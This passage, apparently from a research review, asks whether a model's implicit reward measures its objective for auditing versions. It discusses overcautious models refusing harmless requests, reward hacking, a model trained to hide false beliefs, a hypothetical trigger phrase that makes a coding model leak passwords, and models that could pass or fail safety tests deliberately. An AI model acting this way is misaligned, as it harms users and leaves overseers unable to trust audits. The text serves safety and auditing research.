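Sampling may explain why it did worse. A tuned model sometimes gives a worse response than the untuned model. In the running example, the true reward ranks the tuned model's response lower in 12 per cent of pairs. Forcing the fitted reward to rank that response higher in those pairs moves it away from the true reward.

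### IR³: a separate reward network

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a separate network that reads both the prompt and the response and returns a score, so they don't assume that the prompt is irrelevant. For each prompt, the network is trained to pick out the tuned model's response when it is mixed with four from the untuned model. The calculation above extends to five responses, so the ideal score is again the log-ratio plus an offset for each prompt that training doesn't determine.

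To test the method, they tuned Llama 2 7B towards five different reward models and fitted a reward to each result. The fitted and true rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairwise comparisons. The correlation rose with more data, from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000.

They also retrained the untuned model on the fitted reward. The true reward averaged 2.15 for the untuned model, 4.55 for the tuned one and 4.41 for the retrained one, so retraining recovered 94 per cent of the gain. However, the KL divergence from the tuned model fell by only about half, from 0.046 to 0.024. Ordinary DPO on the same responses reduced the divergence further, to 0.018, but it doesn't produce a separate reward that an auditor can examine.

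Beigi and colleagues wanted a separate reward to look for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the reward network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward network's last layer is linear, so the total score is a sum of contributions from these features. They flagged features that contributed far more than usual to the scores of responses already known to be hacked.

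In a model that had learned to write long answers, the method flagged 22 features tied to habits such as restating points and adding needless caveats. It flagged 19 in an overcautious model, mostly tied to stock refusals and hedging. Retraining the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking, so it is poorly suited to finding kinds that nobody has anticipated.

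### Comparing models without fitting a reward

Model diffing looks for differences between two models without assuming that a reward explains them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines it as identifying differences in the models' internal features or circuits. Some newer methods use only the models' outputs.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the logits of a base model and its fine-tuned version. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. They run both models on ordinary text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, then rank tokens by how often they appear on these lists.

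Logits are fixed only up to a constant for each context, because adding the same number to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit difference is therefore the token's log-ratio plus an unknown constant:

logit_tuned(token) − logit_base(token) = log( π_tuned(token | text) / π_base(token | text) ) + c(text)

Ranking tokens within one context cancels the constant. It doesn't cancel in Kocher and colleagues' second method, which sorts tokens into topics by the size of their logit increases across contexts, but replacing logits with log-probabilities would remove it. Both methods require the two models to share a tokenizer.

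They tested the ranking on a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One pass over ordinary text brought up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, matching the belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate. The results depended on the text used, and Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

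A high-ranking token shows what a belief is about, but not its direction. "JavaScript" also ranked high, and the corresponding belief was that reward models penalise semicolons in JavaScript. A version trained to favour semicolons might produce the same list of high-ranking tokens.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 user prompts and had a language model describe in plain words how each pair of responses differed. They grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group as a hypothesis. They compared this with a method that runs both models' responses through a third model and uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more frequent in one model's responses. The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the language model's were more general. For two versions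 of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model described the preview version as using tables to organise information, while the feature-based method identified more pipe and hyphen characters. By direct count, tables appeared in 0.7 per cent of the stable version's responses and 13.9 per cent of the preview's.

Neither method discovered that a Gemma model had learned to assume its users were female, because the model never stated the assumption in its responses to those prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also has a language model propose differences, then tests each one statistically on prompts that were not used to propose it. This guards against false findings, but the method can still miss differences that the prompts don't bring out.

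### Which answers get worse after an update

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether a large log-ratio between two versions marks the prompts on which the new version does worse. They studied updates of four open model families and looked for questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong. One signal they tested, likelihood drift, is the average log-ratio per token between the two versions.

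No signal worked best on every task. The new version's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while the log-ratio between versions and related measures helped most often with harder mathematics and code. Used alone on the new version's responses, the log-ratio had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. The highest value came from a small set of coding problems with at most 17 regressions per update. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one. The log-ratio shows that the new version has become more likely to give a response, which is weak evidence about whether the response is right.

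### Beyond two versions

Most of this research compares one tuned model with one untuned or older model, but the methods could do more.

| Method | What the researchers compared | What an auditor could compare across three or more versions |
|---|---|---|
| Bou and colleagues | Seven tuned models, each with its own untuned model and a known reward | Scores on one fixed set of responses, but not the weights, because each model supplies its own features |
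| Patel and colleagues | Four tuned models, in the same way | Scores on fixed responses, with the same text encoder for every version |
| Beigi and colleagues | Five models tuned from one base, each with its own true reward | Distances between all the fitted rewards |
| Kocher and colleagues | One base model and one fine-tuned model at a time | Token rankings for every update, on the same text |
| Kempf and colleagues | Two models at a time | How often each described behaviour occurs in every version |
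| Sheng and Lu | Six pairs of older and newer models | Log-ratios over two updates in a row, since the pairs include Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 |

Beigi and colleagues' five models would provide the most useful test, because their true rewards are known. If the distances between the fitted rewards matched the distances between the true ones, an auditor would have some reason to trust fitted rewards to detect a changed objective.

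Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) compared many related models at once in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. They built 25 family trees of seven or nine models, making each model by fine-tuning its parent on one task, such as translation or summarising. For every ordered pair of models, they averaged the log-ratio per token over 100 examples of each task. A parent and child should differ clearly on one task and hardly at all on the others, so the researchers searched for the tree that best fitted this pattern.

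The method found the right parent for 74 per cent of models when the examples came from the training data, but for only 56 per cent when they were new examples of the same tasks. Guessing would be right at most 17 per cent of the time. So the log-ratio partly measures how closely a model fits its particular training examples. If preference tuning has the same effect, an auditor who tests a version on its own preference data will overestimate how much its behaviour has changed elsewhere.

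Other studies follow behaviour over many releases without estimating a reward. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared the responses of 32 models from six families to 10,000 prompts and found that the families had become more alike over time. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) ran identical tests on four years of releases. Adding "right?" to the end of a statement made older models endorse it more often and newer ones less often, with changes of up to 32 percentage points. This reversal would make a good test case for fitted rewards, because a method that compares objectives should detect it.

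*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that none of the earlier drift studies it reviews gives the smallest change it could detect. The closest compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and also measured how much answers vary without any update. A repeated question got a different answer in 2.8 per cent of cases in one measurement and 7.0 per cent in another. An auditor can obtain a similar baseline for fitted rewards by fitting one reward to each of two separate samples from the same version and measuring the distance between the two rewards.

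## Whether an implicit reward is an objective

An auditor who finds the same implicit reward in two versions has learned how training changed their probabilities. To conclude that the versions have the same objective, the auditor needs a further argument:

1. Every tuned model has an implicit reward relative to a reference model.
2. The tuned model's behaviour is optimal for that reward.
3. A reward for which a model's behaviour is optimal is the model's objective.
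4. Therefore, two versions with the same implicit reward have the same objective.

To detect a change, the auditor also needs the reverse to be true, that versions with different implicit rewards have different objectives. This follows only if each model has a single objective and the implicit reward is that objective.

Any two models that give every response some probability have a log-ratio, so the implicit reward exists. But each choice of reference gives a different one. In the earlier example, version 2's reward gap between the best and worst answers was 2, 0.17 or −1.83, depending on the reference. If each of these rewards were the model's objective, the model would have three objectives, one of which ranks the worst answer above the best. The auditor can choose one reference, such as the model that tuning started from, but the reward then describes a round of training at least as much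 as it describes the model.

The tuned model's behaviour is also algebraically guaranteed to be optimal for its implicit reward, as long as "optimal" includes the KL penalty with the same reference model and β. But it is doubtful whether being optimal for this reward means the model has it as an objective.

### Any policy is optimal for some reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that moves between states and receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus works like a KL penalty with a reference policy that gives all actions equal probability. They proved that any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for a family of rewards, one for each way of assigning values to the states.

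With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so it leaves n numbers in the reward function free. For two prompts with three possible answers each, there are six rewards and four independent probabilities, which leaves two free numbers, one offset for each prompt.

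The proof applies regardless of how the policy was produced. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues similarly conclude that a language model's token outputs are always optimal for some reward, though they add that this reward may not be "smooth or well-behaved".

A faulty model is also optimal for some reward. Suppose a training error makes a model return a blank answer 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for the reference model. At β = 1, the implicit reward is 5.70 for a blank answer and −0.36 for all other answers together, a difference of 6.1 points in favour of the blank answer. An engineer would still look for a bug, and this reward is no reason to do otherwise.

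The implicit reward is a second description of the tuned model's probabilities. An auditor can calculate those probabilities exactly from the reward, the reference model and β, but only because the reward was derived from them. To find the implicit reward of an answer to a new prompt, the auditor has to check how likely the tuned model is to give that answer, so attributing the reward to the model yields no prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

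### Goals and decision procedures

A system's behaviour depends on both its objective and how it chooses actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem for machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. They split a person's behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

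One might hope to exclude such planners by preferring simple explanations, the principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct pair must reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

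- a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

They argue that a sensible account of a person, with real preferences and separate biases, is more complex than these. Reversing both the planner and the reward in that account gives a pair of about the same complexity with exactly opposite preferences. The result depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that someone could design one in which it fails.

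The implicit reward resembles the absurd pair that rewards whatever the person does. It is also copied from behaviour and combined with a simple planner, which maximises the reward minus a KL penalty. The reward and the planner can both be reversed without changing the behaviour. In the running example, multiplying each reference probability by exp(−r/β), which favours low rewards, turns rewards of −1, 0 and 1 into the same tuned probabilities that the usual procedure gives for 1, 0 and −1.

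Besides observing a language model's behaviour, its developers know that tuning raised the probabilities of responses judges preferred, which is a good reason to reject the reversed reading. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, which can't be derived from observing behaviour. But it concerns the training, and we can infer little from it about how the finished network chooses.

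A change in implicit reward may reflect a change in the model's beliefs rather than its objective. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can guess an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because they are fairly sure of its drives, such as feeding and fleeing. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. If an update makes a false claim about a medicine more likely, the claim's implicit reward rises whether the new version has absorbed a factual error or learned to mislead people. The paper adds that in conversation, a language model has no actions apart from its words, so an observer can't check what it says against what it does.

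### What a training reward does to a network

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against treating a reward as a model's objective just because developers trained the model on it. A defender of the argument might make this inference when the log-ratio recovers the training reward. Turner's essay concerns reinforcement learning methods such as PPO, in which reward makes the actions that preceded it more likely. Turner describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

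Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising trash and moving towards the bin. It doesn't strengthen computations about the button, because they didn't contribute. The robot can therefore become good at earning reward without aiming at it.

Turner argues that selecting systems for earning high reward need not eventually produce systems that seek reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything correlated with reward. The same problem arises in Hubinger and colleagues' maze of red doors. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it produced animals that care about food, mates and offspring rather than their genes.

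In the essay, Turner claims that trained agents will not primarily value their reward signal. This is compatible with the criterion, because a model can favour polite answers without caring about the score they earned. Turner's other claim, that a reward function doesn't express how good outcomes are, is a more serious problem for the criterion. On Turner's view, a high log-ratio means that training strengthened a response, not that the model values it. Turner adds that a similar lesson applies to the updates that a loss produces, which would include DPO.

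Turner writes that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in ways the essay doesn't analyse. Unlike the robot, a language model has read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward could be among the computations that training strengthens. Gwern has also argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asks for proofs or experiments on the question.

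One advantage of the implicit reward over the training reward is that it reflects what a model learned, including the parts its developers didn't intend. If judges preferred answers with citations, one model might learn to check its facts and another to attach references to anything. The training reward is the same for both, but their log-ratios differ on any prompt where the two habits lead to different answers.

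### Retreating to behaviour

The most promising reply to these objections is to treat the implicit reward only as a behavioural objective, a summary of what the model does, and to make no claim about goals represented inside it. The auditor then does not need to separate a goal from a planner or show that the network values anything.

Counting an implicit reward as a behavioural objective makes the claim that two versions share an objective nearly empty. If the versions have the same reference and the same β, they have the same reward class only if their policies are identical, so "same behavioural objective" would mean "same behaviour". An attributed objective is useful only if it summarises behaviour and predicts what the system will do in new settings, with less information than a full list of its probabilities. For example, "this mouse is after the cheese" predicts where the mouse will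 go when someone moves the cheese.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To calculate MEG, one starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function that scores outcomes. For every level of success the system could reach, one finds the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies serve as predictions of the system's behavior, ranging from aimless to perfectly competent. MEG is the average log-probability that the best of these predictions assigns to the system's actual choices, minus the log-probability of those choices under uniform guessing.

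In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction is that the mouse will move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50. Predicting each direction with probability 0.5 gives −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. MEG would be 0.69 for a mouse that always finds the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random.

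Multiplying the utility by a constant, even a negative one, doesn't change MEG, because the method tries every level of competence. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 with respect to the same utility, and an auditor who tracked only this score could miss a complete reversal between versions. MacDermott and colleagues describe a simple fix, making the score negative when the system does worse than random.

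They also explain why MEG would reveal little about a language model if the utility scored the text itself. With a flexible enough utility function, every deterministic policy has the highest possible goal-directedness towards its own actions. An implicit reward is such a utility because it gives each response its own score. They avoid the problem by measuring goals over other variables, such as the states an agent reaches, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

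The same idea can apply to a tuned language model if the reference model takes the place of uniform guessing. We can then measure how much of the difference between the two models a simple reward predicts. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and the simple reward is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one.

| Answer | Reference model | Tuned model | Prediction from the truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
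| True and blunt | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| True and kind | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| False and blunt | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| False and kind | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The truth reward's prediction comes from the formula for the best policy, with the reward's strength chosen to best fit the tuned model. It improves the average log-probability of the tuned model's answers by 0.193 over the reference model's prediction. The full implicit reward improves it by 0.203, the most any reward could achieve because it equals the KL divergence. The truth reward therefore captures 95 per cent of the change with one adjustable number, whereas the implicit reward needs three. A reward for kindness captures only 5 per cent.

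The claim that tuning made a model more truthful can be tested and found false. If the same reward at the same strength also predicts the change on prompts not used in the fitting, the auditor has a more compact description of the change than a list of probabilities. If that reward later accounts for much less of the change in a new version, the auditor has evidence of a shift and some idea of what kind.

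### Objections to measuring goals

MEG depends on which outcomes the observer thinks to score. MacDermott and colleagues note that a system strongly directed towards something nobody measured can have a misleadingly low score. Their experiment shows how one policy can fit several goals. An agent crossed a small grid towards a goal region beside a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the region from one square to four, the optimal policy's score with respect to the true reward fell, because doing well had become easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. The score stayed high when the method could search for any utility over the squares. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the true one.

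Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse wandering at random is as good at getting cheese as any other mouse. There is also no clear boundary between similar goals. The same tennis match may fit both a player who wants to win and one who wants to win by a certain margin. In their view, looking inside the system does not remove this difficulty, because someone still has to decide which internal states count as which goal. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

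An auditor can accept much of this, because comparing versions requires less than establishing a model's real goal. If the same candidate rewards, tested on the same prompts, fit two versions differently, then the versions differ, even though someone else might have chosen other candidates. The choice of candidates still affects the verdict. If "wins" were the only candidate, the auditor would not notice that a player had started to care about the margin of victory.

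### Testing a goal in several settings

The claim that a system has a particular objective is easier to test when the system pursues the same goal in different circumstances. Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents face sufficiently different rules for what follows their actions, or discount the future differently, then either no single reward fits both or the one that does is unique up to a constant. The claim has some content because it could turn out that no reward fits both agents.

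Suppose a simulated agent with β = 1 chooses door A, which leads to room 1, over door B, which leads to room 2, 88 per cent of the time. This implies a reward gap of 2, which could come from the doors, the rooms, or both. If the experimenters swap the rooms, the agent should still choose A 88 per cent of the time if the gap comes from the doors, but only 12 per cent if it comes from the rooms. If the agent chooses A 12 per cent of the time, the experimenters can test the room explanation by making both doors lead to the same room. The agent should then choose each door half the time. If it still chose A 88 per cent of the time, no combination of door and room rewards could fit all three results.

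This method works less well for a language model that gives a single response, because no later state follows. The condition in the theorem by Cao and colleagues then fails, so the prompt offsets remain undetermined. Every new prompt also counts as a new state, where an implicit reward can have any values. Two settings can therefore test an attribution only if the reward has to depend on something they share, such as whether the answer is true.

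Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues reach a similar view. They show that combining two sources of evidence narrows down the reward further when each leaves different things undetermined. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most sources leave similar things undetermined if they come from the same one. They also prove that, if rewards can depend on the resulting state, a reward inferred in one environment can take essentially any value in another wherever actions have different consequences there. This is a reason for caution about agents, since a reward that matched in an auditor's simulated office might not match in a real one.

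Additional settings do not resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. An agent that minimises the reversed reward would pass every test with the doors. Cao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that they know how the agent chooses.

An attributed goal can predict behaviour well in a simple task. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their grid mazes and swapped the start and the goal, all of which preserved the difficulty. None of these changes significantly affected how well the language model navigated. When they put a locked door in the way, the model fetched the key and reached the marked square in every run. The short description "it is trying to reach the marked square" predicted all of this. It predicted the model's behaviour less well when two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the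 key in 67 per cent of runs, although the stated goal gave no reason to prefer that route.

### An update that changes only style

Four kinds of update show where and why the criterion gives the wrong answer. Unless stated otherwise, the auditor measures both versions against the same reference model at the same β, and treats their objectives as the same if their implicit rewards belong to the same reward class.

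Suppose first that an update changes only layout, such as how often responses contain tables (0.7 per cent in one Gemini version and 13.9 per cent in the other). At β = 1, that difference alone would shift the reward gap between responses with and without a table by about 3.1, whereas the gap between the best and worst answers in the running example is only 2. By the criterion, this is a large change of objective.

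That verdict is wrong for most purposes, and it will be common because implicit rewards respond strongly to the particular tokens in a response, as Razin and colleagues found. Grouping responses by meaning before calculating the log-ratio removes differences in layout, but the auditor has to decide what counts as mere style. If developers had trained the model on the preferences of judges who favoured tables, the extra tables would be what it was trained to produce. The problem of similar goals then returns, since "a helpful answer" and "a helpful answer in a table" could be one goal or two.

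### An update that adds a skill

Suppose the reference model solves a mathematics problem 5 per cent of the time, version 1 solves it 10 per cent of the time and version 2 solves it 80 per cent of the time, and nothing else differs between the two versions. At β = 1, the reward gap between right and wrong answers grows from 0.75 to 4.33. Under the criterion, the objective has changed. It has also changed under the looser criterion that ignores scale, because the gaps on other prompts did not grow with it. Only a comparison of rankings would lead to the right conclusion, which is that version 2 still favours correct solutions and has become better at finding them.

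The result can depend on when the model learned the skill. Suppose version 2 has its own reference model, which learned the mathematics in pretraining and already solves the problem 70 per cent of the time. If preference tuning then multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.1, as it did for version 1, version 2 solves the problem 83 per cent of the time. The two versions have the same reward gap relative to their own references, so the method correctly indicates no change in objective. If version 2 had learned the mathematics during reinforcement learning instead, the method would indicate a changed objective.

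Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate skill from effort. They define goal-directedness as the share of its potential that a model achieves:

(actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − random result)

To estimate a model's abilities, they test it on each part of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choice gives a 15 cm tower. Version 1 reaches 16.5 cm but could reach 17 cm with full use of its abilities. Version 2 reaches 16.8 cm but could reach 17.4 cm. Both versions have a goal-directedness of 0.75, because each achieves 75% of the gain over random choice that its abilities allow. Version 2's taller towers therefore come from greater skill.

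Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in spring 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. A common reason was that they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The goal came from the prompt in every case, so the method measures how fully a model pursues a goal it is given. It would need adapting to goals the model acquired in training.

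Output probabilities alone may not distinguish a version that can solve a problem but holds back from one that can't solve it, since both may give the same answers. If an update then removes the reluctance, the probabilities change just as they would if the model had learned the skill, but in this case the objective may really have changed. Testing the separate abilities before the update could reveal the difference, unless the model holds back on those tests too. An unchanged reward also doesn't show unchanged skill, since a model can rank correct answers highly and almost never produce one.

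### An update that affects one rare prompt

Suppose an update makes a coding model reveal passwords when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one prompt in a million. The two versions' reward functions differ on those prompts, so by the strict criterion the objective has changed. That is the right conclusion if the audit is meant to catch dangerous changes.

An auditor who works from samples would almost certainly reach the opposite conclusion. A test on 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including the phrase. Even if the auditor tested every prompt and weighted each by how often it occurs, and the update exactly reversed the rewards on the rare prompt containing the phrase, the EPIC distance would be only 0.001 if all prompts had reward gaps of similar size. A distance weighted by frequency is small when a change affects only rare prompts, however harmful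 the change is.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for agents with a fixed mix of starting situations, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to cases that never occur. For a language model, a prompt missing from the auditor's test set is such a case, so equal rewards on the test set do not constrain the reward on that prompt.

It is less clear whether revealing passwords after one phrase is a new objective. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might be told apart from a spurious one by whether it still predicts behaviour when circumstances change. By that test, a model that reveals passwords only after an exact phrase has learned a rule, and it would have a goal if it also looked for other ways to leak them. The auditor needs to know about both, but a model with the goal is likely to cause trouble in situations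 nobody has thought to test.

### Two networks with equal outputs and different workings

Suppose two networks give every response to every prompt the same probability, but one plans its answers towards a goal and the other retrieves them from an enormous store of memorised cases. Their log-ratios are identical against any reference, so by the criterion they have the same objective. This is correct for behavioural objectives but wrong for objectives represented inside a network, because only the planning network has one.

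Two networks that behave alike but reach their answers in different ways could respond differently to the same further training. Turner suggests that training most easily changes a network in ways that build on the concepts and reasoning it already has. For example, someone who already runs from wolves may learn from one encounter with a bear to avoid all large furry animals. An auditor who wants to know what the next version will be like therefore has a reason to care how the current one works.

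An auditor can confirm that two networks agree on the tested prompts, but not on every prompt. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned internal goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves its goals. Two versions could therefore match throughout an audit and differ afterwards.

Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the internal states of the model in their mazes. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. After the model had reasoned in writing, its internal states contained less information about the map and more about the next move. A network that had only memorised moves would probably lack such a map, so probes might distinguish two networks that make the same moves.

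But when a model plans to reach a square that the prompt has marked, the goal still comes from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the same point about experiments on deception. Researchers often give a model a reason to deceive, so its behaviour can be explained by an objective that comes entirely from outside the model. Some experiments gave evidence of an internal mechanism for deception, but none of the designs the paper tested could show that the objective originated in the model. The paper's authors know of no experiment that has shown this.
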